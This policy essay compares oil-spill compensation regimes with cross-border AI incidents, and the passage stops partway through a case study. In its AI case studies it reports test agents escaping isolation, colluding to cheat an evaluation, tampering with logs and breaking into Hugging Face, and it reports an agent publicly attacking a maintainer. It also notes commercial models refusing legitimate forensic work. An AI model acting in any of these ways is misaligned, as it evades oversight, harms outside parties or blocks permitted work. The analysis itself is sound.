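# Responding to AI incidents before anyone knows who is responsible

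## What it means to respond before responsibility is known

A respond-first arrangement is a set of rules and funding that lets people act against a spreading harm, and be paid for doing so, before anyone knows who is responsible. The most developed example covers oil spills from tankers. When the oil comes ashore, the coastal state cleans it up at once, and insurers, shipowners and an international fund pay later, sometimes without anyone ever finding the ship's owner. It is an open question whether the same approach could work for harm that AI systems cause across borders.

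Suppose hospital computers in three countries start failing on the same morning. Engineers can see a program moving from one network to the next, but they cannot tell which company's AI model drives it, who set it running, or whether that person meant harm. Or suppose oil is washing up on the beaches of two neighbouring states and no ship has reported a leak. In either case, somebody has to decide that day whether to send people and spend money, even though it may take years to find out who is responsible, if anyone ever does.

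### The three steps of attribution

Attribution means working out where a harm came from. It involves three findings that people tend to confuse. The first is the technical source, such as the ship that leaked or the system that did the damage. The second is the operator, meaning whoever was running it. The third is liability, which is a finding that a person, company or state is legally responsible for the harm.

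In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, a Hoover Institution essay on hacking, Lin uses an invented break-in to distinguish the machine used in an attack, the person operating it and the party ultimately responsible. George, at a keyboard in Greece, hijacks a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, aged 84, and uses it to take control of a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. He is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group. The head of that group recently had dinner with a friend in the Russian security service who mentioned having trouble with the San Francisco facility. Technicians can find Karen's machine from network records, but identifying George takes more than forensics, since anyone could have used that keyboard. Lin thinks one could make a plausible case that Greece, China, the crime group or Russia is ultimately responsible, and that choosing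 among them is a matter of policy and politics as well as evidence.

Someone trying to stop the damage needs to know only part of this. According to Lin, the victim has to quickly and correctly identify the instrument causing the harm and find a way to stop it. The administrators in San Francisco can cut off Karen's machine without knowing about George. A crew cleaning up an oil spill on a beach needs to know how thick the oil is and where the current is taking it, but can work for weeks without knowing the ship's name.

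Responders can start before they know who operates an AI agent (a program that plans and takes actions on someone's behalf). Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, contained an intrusion in July 2026 before learning that the agent came from OpenAI. Knowing the operator sometimes helps, because the agent may come back by another route and the company that hosts its model can suspend the account behind it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues, 2026) attaches much weight to this power. Liability determines who pays for the harm but does not stop it.

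The three findings also take very different amounts of time, and reaching one does not establish the next. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about cyber operations by states, where its third level is the commander who authorised the attack. Its clearest case is NotPetya, self-spreading malware that did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries in 2017. US prosecutors indicted six Russian military intelligence officers for it in October 2020, but it is still undocumented who authorised letting it spread beyond Ukraine. A hospital or port that waited for even the earliest of those findings before responding would have waited about three years.

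### The Torrey Canyon

The oil treaties grew out of a spill whose technical source was never in doubt. On the morning of 18 March 1967, the Torrey Canyon, one of the first supertankers, ran onto the Seven Stones reef between Cornwall and the Scilly Isles with about 120,000 tons of crude oil aboard. Responsibility was harder to settle, as Rares (2017) recounts in *Ships that Changed the Law*. A Bermudian company owned the ship, and an American oil company owned part of that company. The ship flew the Liberian flag, had an Italian master and crew, and carried insurance from both Britain and the United States. British Petroleum, which had chartered the ship for the voyage, sent all the detergent it could find but disclaimed any responsibility for the pollution, saying it did not own the ship.

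The Royal Navy was spraying detergent within twelve hours of the grounding. The chemicals were highly toxic and killed many birds and marine animals. Meanwhile the government left the salvage to the companies, and a junior defence minister, Maurice Foley, said it clearly had "no responsibility in law for what has happened". Ten days after the grounding, with the ship broken in two and nearly all the oil gone, the government changed its mind and bombed the wreck. MarineLink's *Today in Maritime History* describes this as a radical step because the wreck lay outside Britain's three-mile territorial sea. The bombing did not work very well, as about a quarter of the bombs missed and spring tides put out the first fires. Oil reached 120 miles of Cornish coast and 50 miles of Normandy, and the clean-up reportedly cost the two governments more than $16 million.

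Getting that money back took until November 1969. An English court needed something belonging to the owners within its reach, and the ship had sunk. In July 1967 a sister ship, the Lake Palourde, stopped in Singapore, where a British government lawyer and a court bailiff boarded it within minutes and fixed a warrant to the mainmast. The ship's insurer posted a bond of $8.4 million to free it. French officials chased the ship in a launch as far as the three-mile limit but failed to catch it, and had to wait another year until it stopped in Rotterdam.

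Arresting a ship did not settle who was liable. According to *Our History* by ITOPF, the technical body that tanker owners set up after the spill, recovery at the time broadly depended on proving the shipowner negligent. The master's errors made that look feasible, but it was unclear whether the crew legally worked for the owner or the charterer. The response also gave the owners a defence. When a Colonel Wooton claimed for damage to an island he leased, their lawyers replied that most of the oil had escaped because Britain had bombed the ship. Even after a complete win, English law would have let the owners limit their liability to about £1.75 million, roughly a quarter of what the two governments wanted. The governments settled for £3 million, which did not cover the loss.

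### One set of rules for response, one for the owner, one for the fund

Britain asked for new law before the settlement. It complained to the United Nations shipping agency, now the International Maritime Organization (IMO), that existing rules took too little account of countries that had no interest in a ship or its cargo but whose coasts lay in its path. The treaties that followed dealt with parts of the problem separately.

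The Intervention Convention of 1969 covers the power of coastal states to act against foreign ships on the high seas when an accident threatens their coasts with oil, and so gave after-the-fact approval to what Britain had done. Payment is covered separately, by the other treaties.

The Civil Liability Convention, also from 1969, covers the owner's liability. According to IMO's *Liability and compensation*, the questions under discussion were who should be responsible, on what basis, and for how much. The IOPC Funds' *Explanatory Note* (2025) sets out the four parts of the answer in the 1992 version, which most states now apply.

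- Liability is strict, meaning that nobody has to prove fault. The owner escapes only by proving that the damage came from an act of war or a grave natural disaster, or wholly from a third party's sabotage or from the authorities' negligence in maintaining lights and other navigational aids.
- Liability is channelled. Claims under the convention go to the registered owner and to nobody else, and victims may not sue the crew, the pilot, the charterer, the ship's manager or the salvors. The owner can pursue others later under national law.
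- Liability is capped, according to the ship's size. An owner loses the cap only by causing the damage deliberately, or recklessly and knowing that damage would probably follow.
- Insurance is compulsory for any tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of persistent oil, the heavier kinds that do not quickly evaporate, and victims can claim directly from the insurer.

Strict liability was the contentious part. Several national associations of maritime lawyers objected that it was foreign to the law of the sea, and that carrying oil, unlike carrying nuclear material, was not dangerous enough to call for exceptional treatment. They lost, and every IMO convention on oil pollution from ships since then has made the shipowner strictly liable.

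Most of the insurance comes from protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, mutual insurers owned by shipowners, who use them to cover one another's liabilities to outsiders. The main group of clubs covers about 90% of the world's tanker tonnage. The chapter *Insurance and Compensation Funds* describes the clubs as pooled self-insurance and says another layer is needed above them because insurers have limited capacity to bear catastrophic losses and some claims fall outside the policy.

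The next layer up is an international fund that oil importers pay for. Some delegates in 1969 thought the owner's limits were too low, and a second conference created the fund in 1971 so that the cargo side would share the cost with the shipping side. Its successor, the 1992 Fund, is the main International Oil Pollution Compensation Fund (IOPC Fund). It pays when the damage exceeds the owner's cap, when the owner has a valid defence, or when the owner and the insurer cannot pay in full. A third tier, the Supplementary Fund, followed in 2003 for states that choose to join. The IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* lists 123 member states for the 1992 Fund and 34 for the Supplementary Fund.

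The treaties state their limits in Special Drawing Rights (SDR), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account. One SDR was worth about $1.33 at the end of March 2025. Each fund's figure includes what the tiers below it have paid.

| Tier | Who pays | Limit for one spill |
|---|---|---|
| Shipowner, under the 1992 Civil Liability Convention | The owner's insurer, usually a P&I club | SDR 4.51 million ($6 million) for a ship of up to 5,000 gross tonnage, rising to SDR 89.77 million ($119 million) at 140,000 |
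| 1992 Fund | Companies that receive oil by sea in member states | SDR 203 million in all ($270 million) |
| Supplementary Fund | Companies that receive oil by sea in the states that have joined it | SDR 750 million in all ($997 million) |

The shipowner's cap rises by SDR 631 for each extra unit of tonnage between the two ends of the scale. The Torrey Canyon measured 61,263 gross tons, according to *International Maritime Conventions Volume III*, so a ship of her size would today have a cap of around SDR 40 million ($53 million), and the 1992 Fund would cover up to another SDR 163 million. For a small coastal tanker, the Fund pays nearly everything above the first $6 million.

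The original fund could pay up to SDR 30 million per spill. Governments have raised that ceiling repeatedly, usually after a disaster showed it was too low. The Supplementary Fund, however, has never had to pay a claim.

A claimant to the 1992 Fund must show that the damage came from a tanker or another craft built or adapted to carry oil in bulk, but does not have to show who owned it. The Fund has paid claims without proof of ownership, as with the spill from the barge Gulfstream off Tobago in 2024.

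### Response money and compensation money

All of this pays for harm that has already happened and work already done. Response money pays for stopping and containing an incident, including the boats, booms, beach crews and engineers. Compensation money comes afterwards and covers losses, such as a fishing season or a hotel's summer bookings, and the reasonable costs of the response. The IOPC Funds mainly provide compensation. Their summary of the benefits of membership describes compensation for governments that "have incurred costs for clean-up operations or preventive measures", so the state has already spent the money by the time it claims.

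In June 2024 a dredger struck the small tanker Marine Honour at a terminal in Singapore, and about 400 cubic metres of fuel oil escaped. The ship's insurer, QBE, paid for a large part of the clean-up and claimed it back from the 1992 Fund, which agreed in March 2025 to a provisional payment of $11 million. Government agencies claimed a further 18.4 million Singapore dollars for their response. By the end of 2025, a year and a half after the spill, the IOPC Funds had approved 2.8 million of that and were still assessing the rest. Singapore could afford to wait for the money more easily than many coastal states could.

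The promise of repayment still helps on the first day, because an official who expects to recover the cost of a response will hesitate less before spending the money. The oil spill treaties partly encourage this by letting a state recover the cost of preventive measures even if no oil escapes, provided there was a grave and imminent threat of pollution. But the state acts at its own risk, because someone else will later judge whether the measures were reasonable.

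### What counts as an AI incident

The nearest thing to an agreed vocabulary for AI comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich states. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" directly or indirectly results in harm. This covers injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights or of legal protections for fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that "could plausibly lead to" such harm is an AI hazard. The distinction matters little to a responder, as with a tanker that is aground but not yet leaking, so "AI incident" is best taken to include near misses.

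Such incidents cross borders easily because the person who runs a system, the company whose model it uses and the victims may be in different countries. Chocron and colleagues mention a suspected Chinese state group that used Claude Code, a coding agent from the American company Anthropic, against about thirty targets. They also mention a lone operator who used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies.

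Several parties can shape what an AI agent does. One company develops the model, and another may host it. A deployer gives the agent tools and instructions, a user sets it a task, and a stranger's web page may contain text that diverts it from that task. Each party sees only part of what happened. The victim sees the hostile traffic but doesn't know which account is behind it, while the model's vendor can see the account but not what the agent did outside the vendor's systems. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agent misbehavior, asks whether to hold responsible the agent that carried out a harmful request, the developers whose framework gave it unrestricted access to a computer, or the provider that trained the model, and leaves the question open. The drafters of the 1969 convention on liability for oil pollution faced a similar problem with shipowners, charterers and crews, and resolved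 it by making the registered owner liable. AI agents have no registered owner, and no equivalent of the port inspections that check a ship's insurance certificate.

Tracing an agent's operator may get easier. Chocron and colleagues propose that an authorised body plant a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it, such as a made-up reference code in a support message, note the time, and ask the model's vendor to search its logs for the phrase within a narrow window. If the operator filters incoming text, the body would instead plant a combination of topic and tone that the agent needs to do its job. In their tests, the simple version found the right session almost every time when the operator was not trying to hide. The method requires a vendor that keeps logs and cooperates, and it does not work on agents whose operators run the model on their own machines. When it works, it identifies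 an account, but a court still has to decide who must pay.

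## Two oil spills handled with no known owner

In two recent cases the 1992 Fund agreed to pay for a spill although nobody knew whose ship had caused it. Off Tobago in 2024, responders could see the wreck the oil came from but could not find its owner or operator. In 2021, Israel had only tar on its beaches and a long list of ships that had passed by, and it never established the source.

### Tobago, 2024

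On the morning of 7 February 2024, Trinidad and Tobago's coast guard reported a capsized vessel about 200 metres off the southern end of Tobago, leaking what looked like oil. Nobody had sent a distress call and there was no sign of life aboard. Divers later found the name Gulfstream on the bow. The vessel was a tank barge without an engine, and the tug that had been towing it, the Solo Creed, had let it go and left.

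Trinidad and Tobago (2024) gave the Fund a dated account of the response. On 8 February Tobago opened its emergency operations centre at Tier 2, the level for spills too big for the island's own resources. More than 200 people, some of them volunteers, began laying booms and cleaning beaches. A day later the energy ministry hired the national oil company and, through it, a five-person team from the specialist firm Oil Spill Response Limited, which worked free for the first five days and then charged.

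The first attempts to stop the leak were unsuccessful. Two sets of booms around the wreck failed in strong currents. Divers tried to plug the hull but could see little in the murky water, and the shifting barge made it dangerous to work underneath. On 22 February, fifteen days after the oil came ashore, the government approved a contract with two American salvage companies. It reported the spill to the IOPC Funds the same day.

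The 1992 Fund sent ITOPF, the tanker owners' technical body, to advise on the clean-up from 26 February, the day traces of the oil reached Bonaire, a Dutch island some 830 km away. The Fund's member states had not yet considered whether the treaties covered the spill, so the Fund was helping with a response it might never have to pay for.

Meanwhile, Trinidad and Tobago was paying the bills. By 6 April it had spent an estimated 85 million Trinidad and Tobago dollars (TTD), about $12.5 million, and it expected the total to reach TTD 160 million. Tobago's regional assembly was also giving financial relief to people in the fishing trade, where sales had fallen even though tests found no effect on the fish.

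According to the IOPC Funds, the Fund could repay any of this only if the spill affected a member state, the oil was persistent, and the vessel was a "ship" as defined in the 1992 Civil Liability Convention. Tests by the country's marine institute and the Fund's experts showed that the oil was persistent.

Deciding whether an old barge counted as a ship took more investigation. According to the IOPC Funds' *Incident in Trinidad and Tobago* (2024), the secretariat asked the society that had once certified the barge whether it had been built to go to sea, but got no useful details. However, a former insurer confirmed that it had issued a certificate for 2012 under the Convention, and US Coast Guard records showed that the barge had traded between seaports on the east coast.

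On 1 May 2024, 84 days after the oil came ashore, the Fund authorised its Director to pay claims. Part of that time was probably spent waiting for the spring meeting of member states. The Fund paid even though Trinidad and Tobago, which had joined both conventions, had never written them into its own law.

Payment has been much slower than the decision to pay. The Fund opened a claims office in Trinidad in June 2024, but by late September 2025 it had paid only TTD 29.8 million. By 6 March 2026, according to the IOPC Funds' *Gulfstream* (2026), it had paid about TTD 60.6 million, or 18% of the TTD 329.6 million ($48.5 million) claimed. The delay came from assessing claims, not from the treaty limit, which is about TTD 1.8 billion for this spill. The Fund's experts had dealt with 306 of the 357 claims and approved TTD 70 million, so either the 51 remaining claims include some very large ones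 or the experts cut the others heavily.

The Fund has paid much more because there was no insured owner. An insurer would have paid roughly the first TTD 39.9 million, about two-thirds of everything the Fund had paid by March 2026.

The search for that owner has turned up many documents but has not identified anyone. The barge had been in poor condition for years. In Panama it leaked so badly that it had to be pumped out to stay afloat. In 2023, after the pier's operator sued over unpaid fees, a court sold it for $7,496, the amount of the court's expenses. It then lay aground on a beach until the Solo Creed collected it on 30 December.

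After the spill, a man in Nigeria claimed to have bought both vessels in August 2023. His bill of sale gave a price of $350,000 for the barge, misspelled its name and had no notary's stamp. In the IOPC Funds' *Gulfstream* (2025), the secretariat says it believes the claim was an attempt to divert attention from the true owners.

The tug's papers were no more reliable. Zanzibar's registry first listed the owner as a person living in Panama, then supplied a new certificate, dated about a week after the spill, that named a company in Guyana. Guyana's commercial registry does not list that company.

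Angola arrested the tug in early May 2024 for entering restricted zones around oil fields. Lawyers for Trinidad and Tobago obtained their own arrest order in Luanda, and guards were posted on board. Shortly before the Fund's meetings that November, Trinidad and Tobago's government learned that the tug had escaped. It hired a company to search by satellite and tried to trace the crew, but the tug was still missing as of 6 March 2026.

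By August 2024 salvors had pumped 32,675 barrels of oil out of the barge, and the authorities then sold the barge for scrap. Only one buyer bid for the oil because nobody could establish where it had come from. The oil sold in late 2025 for about $986,000, or some $30 a barrel, and that sum will be deducted from the government's claims.

None of these dead ends delayed the victims' claims. A claims manager at the IOPC Funds wrote that the uncertainty over ownership had affected the handling of the incident "but not the processing of claims".

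### Israel, 2021

On 17 February 2021, during a winter storm, tar began washing up on Israel's Mediterranean coast, though nobody had reported a spill. By the next evening inspectors had found it along most of the shoreline, in pieces ranging from one-centimetre balls to slabs about a metre across. It eventually polluted 170 km of coast.

*Sinistre survenu en Israël* (2021), the Israeli government's submission to the Fund, describes a clean-up and an investigation that ran at the same time. The government activated its national contingency plan on 18 February and contacted the Fund the next day. On 23 February it set aside 45 million shekels, more than $13 million, for the clean-up and for monitoring the sea. About 12,000 volunteers took part, and by the end of May the crews had sent about 1,360 tonnes of oily waste for treatment.

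A thorough investigation did not find the ship responsible. Satellite images showed a slick at sea on 11 February, but investigators who inquired at the next ports of call found no evidence against any ship that had been near it. A wider search produced 39 suspects. Laboratories showed that the tar was crude oil, so the investigators could rule out every ship that did not carry crude, and a computer model of the slick's drift helped them cut the list to two tankers.

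The Aegean Harmony had left a routine sample of its cargo at an Israeli oil terminal, and the sample did not match the tar. A television channel had named the Minerva Helen as a suspect, but two Israeli inspectors went to Greece, examined the ship and ruled it out.

The investigators then looked further back and found the Emerald, a tanker that had crossed the area carrying its cargo on 1 and 2 February, with its tracking signal off for 23 hours. Its ownership had changed in December 2020, and it seemed to have no valid insurance. But it did not call in Israel or in any country with diplomatic ties to Israel, so the investigators could not inspect or sample it. The government conceded that its evidence was circumstantial and did not prove that the Emerald was the source.

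The Fund's Executive Committee, the group of member states that decides whether the treaties cover an incident, met on 22 and 23 July 2021 and agreed unanimously to pay. The wait was nearly twice as long as in the Tobago case, and laboratory work took up most of it. The Fund's expert took samples from the beaches on 11 March, but Israel did not receive the report until 17 June.

| Days after the oil came ashore | Tobago, 2024 | Israel, 2021 |
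|---|---|---|
| Emergency plan in operation | 1 | 1 |
| Government contacts the Fund | 15 | 2 |
| Fund's first expert on site | 19 | 22 |
| Government money | TTD 85 million spent by day 59 | ILS 45 million set aside on day 6 |
| Fund agrees to pay | 84 | 156 |

Israel's claimants have fared worse than Tobago's. According to the IOPC Funds' *Siniestro en Israel* (2024), the Fund had received 470 claims totalling ILS 39.8 million by 6 March 2024 and had paid about ILS 4.6 million. It had rejected 360 of the claims, nearly all from people in the fishing trade, because they lacked supporting information or did not show that the spill had caused the loss.

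Claimants lose their rights if they do not sue the Fund within three years, so the remaining claimants sued in the maritime court in Haifa in February 2024. They included the Israeli government, which claimed ILS 25.9 million for its own costs and those of the municipalities. Both sides said they were still looking for a settlement, and the case remained open at the end of 2025.

### Proving that it was some tanker

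The Fund could pay Israel because the 1992 Fund Convention does not require a claimant to identify the ship that caused the damage. Article 4 does require the claimant to prove that the damage resulted from an incident involving one or more ships, and the Fund owes nothing without that proof.

In October 2002, the Executive Committee concluded from this that the Convention also covers persistent oil from an unidentified ship, provided that the oil came from a "ship" as the Civil Liability Convention defines it. The IOPC Funds' *Record of Decisions of the July 2021 Sessions* (2021) restates this interpretation. The claimant has to show that the oil came from such a ship, to the satisfaction of the Fund or, if they disagree, of a court. This is a class test, because the claimant has to prove only that the source belongs to a covered class, in this case tankers and similar craft.

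Israel met it by elimination. Two Israeli laboratories and the Fund's own experts found that the tar was crude oil, and therefore persistent. The Fund's experts also found that all the samples came from a single source. The area had no crude oil platforms or pipelines, and Israel had ruled out sources on land, so a tanker was the only possible source left.

The tar's chemical composition was consistent with crude oil washing, in which crews clean a tanker's cargo tanks with crude oil. The experts concluded that an unknown tanker had recently dumped the residue illegally, which ruled out an old spill as the source.

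The evidence could not show that the Emerald was responsible, and a court would have needed much more to hold the ship's owner liable. But it was enough for the Fund, because every plausible suspect was a tanker. The Fund's decision would still have been sound if the investigators had named the wrong one.

The method worked in Israel because very few things at sea contain crude oil, and because the authorities knew where the platforms and pipelines were. Fuel oil on the same beaches would have been much harder to trace to a tanker, since cargo ships and ferries burn it too. The method also requires the state to investigate, and Israel used satellite images, drift models and help from several foreign agencies. A poorer state might struggle to do as much, although the Fund sent its own experts to both countries.

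In Tobago the claimants did not need the class test because the barge was available to inspect, although Trinidad and Tobago still cited the 2002 interpretation in its submission. The dispute was over whether the barge belonged to the covered class.

The search for the ship continued after the Fund agreed to pay for the spill in Israel. Several delegations asked the Director to keep looking so that the Fund could reclaim the money from the owner or the insurer. At the end of 2025 the IOPC Funds still listed the case as "Incident in Israel", while nearly every other case was listed under the name of a ship.

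### What the test excludes

The Fund may pay a claimant who cannot name the ship, but only if the ship and the oil are of kinds it covers. The definition of a ship includes oil-carrying craft "of any type whatsoever", and the Fund's member states have usually interpreted it broadly. They accepted the Pontoon 300, a flat-topped barge that sank off the United Arab Emirates in 1998, because it had been carrying oil from one place to another. They also accepted the Al Jaziah 1, a tanker built for inland waters that lacked basic navigation equipment, because it was operating at sea when the accident happened in 2000.

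The IOPC Funds did not accept the case of the Redfferm, a barge involved in a 2009 spill in Nigeria, because they held that it was not a ship. The case was still on the Executive Committee's agenda in November 2025, sixteen years after the spill, when Nigeria's delegation spoke of the "complexity and uncertainty of the status of the vessel" (IOPC Funds, 2025). This suggests that a class test is quick only when it is clear what belongs to the class. The treaty's drafters had ordinary tankers in mind, and the hard cases have been barges and river craft that are sometimes used as tankers.

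On 10 March 2025, the ship Solong collided with the tanker Stena Immaculate off the north-east coast of England. Both ships were known from the start, the United Kingdom belongs to the 1992 Fund, and the Stena Immaculate appeared to meet the definition of a ship. But it was reportedly carrying jet fuel, which is not a persistent oil. Marine Link's *IOPC Funds Not Relevant to Stena Immaculate Collision* (2025) reports the Fund's statement that the 1992 conventions would not cover any pollution claims, so victims would have had to rely on other law even if they could prove who was responsible. The Fund could answer within hours because it only needed to know what kind of oil was on board.

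## Three AI incidents and what was known at each stage

Israel's investigators could not prove which ship was to blame, but they had tar that any competent laboratory could test. In an AI incident, most of the evidence is in private logs, split between the victim, the model's vendor and whoever runs the agent. How soon anyone can stop the harm or trace it depends a good deal on which of them notices first.

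In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which shut them out before it knew whose they were. In February 2026, an agent published an attack on a volunteer software maintainer, and the person running it stayed anonymous. In September 2025, Anthropic caught a group using Claude Code for espionage, and it believes the Chinese state sponsors the group.

### The break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026

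OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could exploit security flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and the other was a research model it never meant to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it ran the test in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. On 8 July the agents reached the public internet.

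According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents then inferred that Hugging Face might hold material relevant to the test, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into its systems. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for its site, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for its cloud accounts, internal network and messaging platform.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection only to "earlier this week". The company's monitoring software, which uses a language model to pick out real threats from routine alerts, flagged the intrusion. The agents had spread through several groups of servers over the weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week, so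 the weekend timing probably delayed the company by some hours.

By 16 July the company had closed the route the agents came in by, removed them from its servers, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the break-in to the police. It knew that an autonomous agent system had carried out the break-in, because it had a log of more than 17,000 events spread over many short-lived computing environments. It did not know which model the agents used. It suggested either a commercial model that someone had tricked into misbehaving or a freely downloadable one with no restrictions. Both guesses were wrong, but this did not affect the clean-up.

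Finding a model to analyse the log slowed the response. Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the analysis because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards did not distinguish investigators from attackers. It switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Companies without the hardware to run such a model could be unable to analyse their logs this quickly.

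### When Hugging Face learned whose agents they were

Hugging Face found out on 20 July, partly by luck, four days after it announced the break-in and nine days after the agents first got into its servers.

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had exposed any of OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity inside its research network, which seemed unrelated to the break-in. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and began shutting the test down about five and a half hours after the alert. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials.

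Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. Each company had part of the answer, and they had to share what they knew to see it. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its own agents were probably responsible, and it told the public on 21 July.

According to OpenAI, the actions that triggered the alert on 19 July played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's own network alone that weekend, the link might have taken much longer to find.

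Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. California says in its lawsuit that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it, days later. According to a Reuters report carried in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat was contained and someone had alerted the FBI. The dates in the technical report support Reuters on the timing, but they also show that OpenAI found the connection through its own investigation.

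OpenAI had earlier warnings too. On 27 June its monitoring picked up suspicious scanning in the research network. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test need not stop. On 5 July responders found that someone or something had gained administrator access to an internal server, so they took the server offline and rebuilt it. The security tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were on the internet the next day. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and it is now writing rules on which agent behaviour staff must escalate.

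OpenAI had evidence of trouble two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers, but Hugging Face had no way to see it. This is roughly like a tanker crew knowing that its ship is leaking and not reporting it, except that a passing aircraft or satellite may spot the oil slick anyway.

### Two kinds of containment

Hugging Face contained the incident on its own servers without knowing the source, but the agents were still running inside OpenAI. On 19 July, some of them took administrator control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. Only OpenAI could stop them at the source. It had blocked new runs of the test by 20 July, reported the whole family of research models shut down by 23 July, and ended all use of the model mainly responsible on 25 July. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version that it had missed.

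Other people depended on that second effort. OpenAI said in its later updates that during the incident the agents had used credentials already exposed online to get into four accounts, each on a different outside service. They used one as a relay and another for storage, and only read the contents of the other two. The agents also broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service. OpenAI was still notifying the services on 28 July, and some of them may have had no reason to look for a break-in until OpenAI contacted them.

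### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine what the agents had done. They published their findings in late August, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises them. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had developed a way of cheating that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

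METR counted about 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face. In its first statement, OpenAI said the models were trying to get the test solutions, but METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

The investigation was narrow. According to the opening of the report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted, three people worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July, which OpenAI had defined as the period of the incident. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They still depended on OpenAI for access, whereas the 1992 Fund's expert in Israel could take samples from the beach without the consent of the suspect ships' owners.

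### Who is answerable in law

The technical source and the operator were known within about ten days of the break-in. OpenAI had built the models, hosted them and set their task. Legal responsibility is still unsettled. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said on 21 July that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint.

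On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law. The group argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

The suit relies on a California law in force since January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the relevant section, which bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system "autonomously caused the harm". This is much weaker than the strict liability of the oil treaties, because the plaintiffs still have to prove the rest of their case. The computer crime provision they cite covers someone who "knowingly" gains access without permission,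 and OpenAI says the agents' actions were unintended. The section also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", which may be a problem for a group whose computers nobody broke into.

Alabama joined a multi-state letter to OpenAI in early August, and on 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena over what he called a complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards. California sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public, and that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". No court has ruled on these allegations. The defendants include a hundred unnamed "Does", the usual placeholder in California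 for parties the plaintiff may identify later.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to declare OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance and order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Hugging Face did not bring this suit or the non-profit's, and California could win without anyone repaying Hugging Face for what it spent on its response.

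Hugging Face paid the first costs itself, including staff working around the clock, forensic specialists and rebuilding its systems. Its disclosure does not include the amounts. OpenAI later helped in kind by contributing to Hugging Face's review and giving it access to models for security work. OpenAI also paid for its own investigation and, according to Insurance Journal, said in August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research systems.

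The case is only modestly international. Both companies are American, though Hugging Face has a large office in Paris and users all over the world. The agents took credentials from servers in four cloud regions, which OpenAI's report does not name. The report also says the agents started with 14 user credentials that someone had left exposed, but not where those users live.

### An agent whose operator stayed anonymous, February 2026

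Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to the code. Shambaugh rejected it because the project wants a human involved in each contribution and had set that task aside for newcomers. The agent looked up his past work and published a blog post that accused him by name of prejudice and of protecting his own position. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue built largely from news reports, lists the case as incident 1373.

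Detecting the post took no effort because it was public and named Shambaugh. He could close the proposal, but he could not contain the agent, which ran on somebody else's computer and posted to its own website. The agent later published an apology and kept submitting code to other projects. Outsiders could not tell which model it was using.

About a week after the post, someone wrote to Shambaugh claiming to be the operator. According to Shambaugh's blog, this person described the agent as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software and denied telling it to attack him. The agent switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything it was doing. The operator gave no name and did not explain why the agent had kept running for six days after the post.

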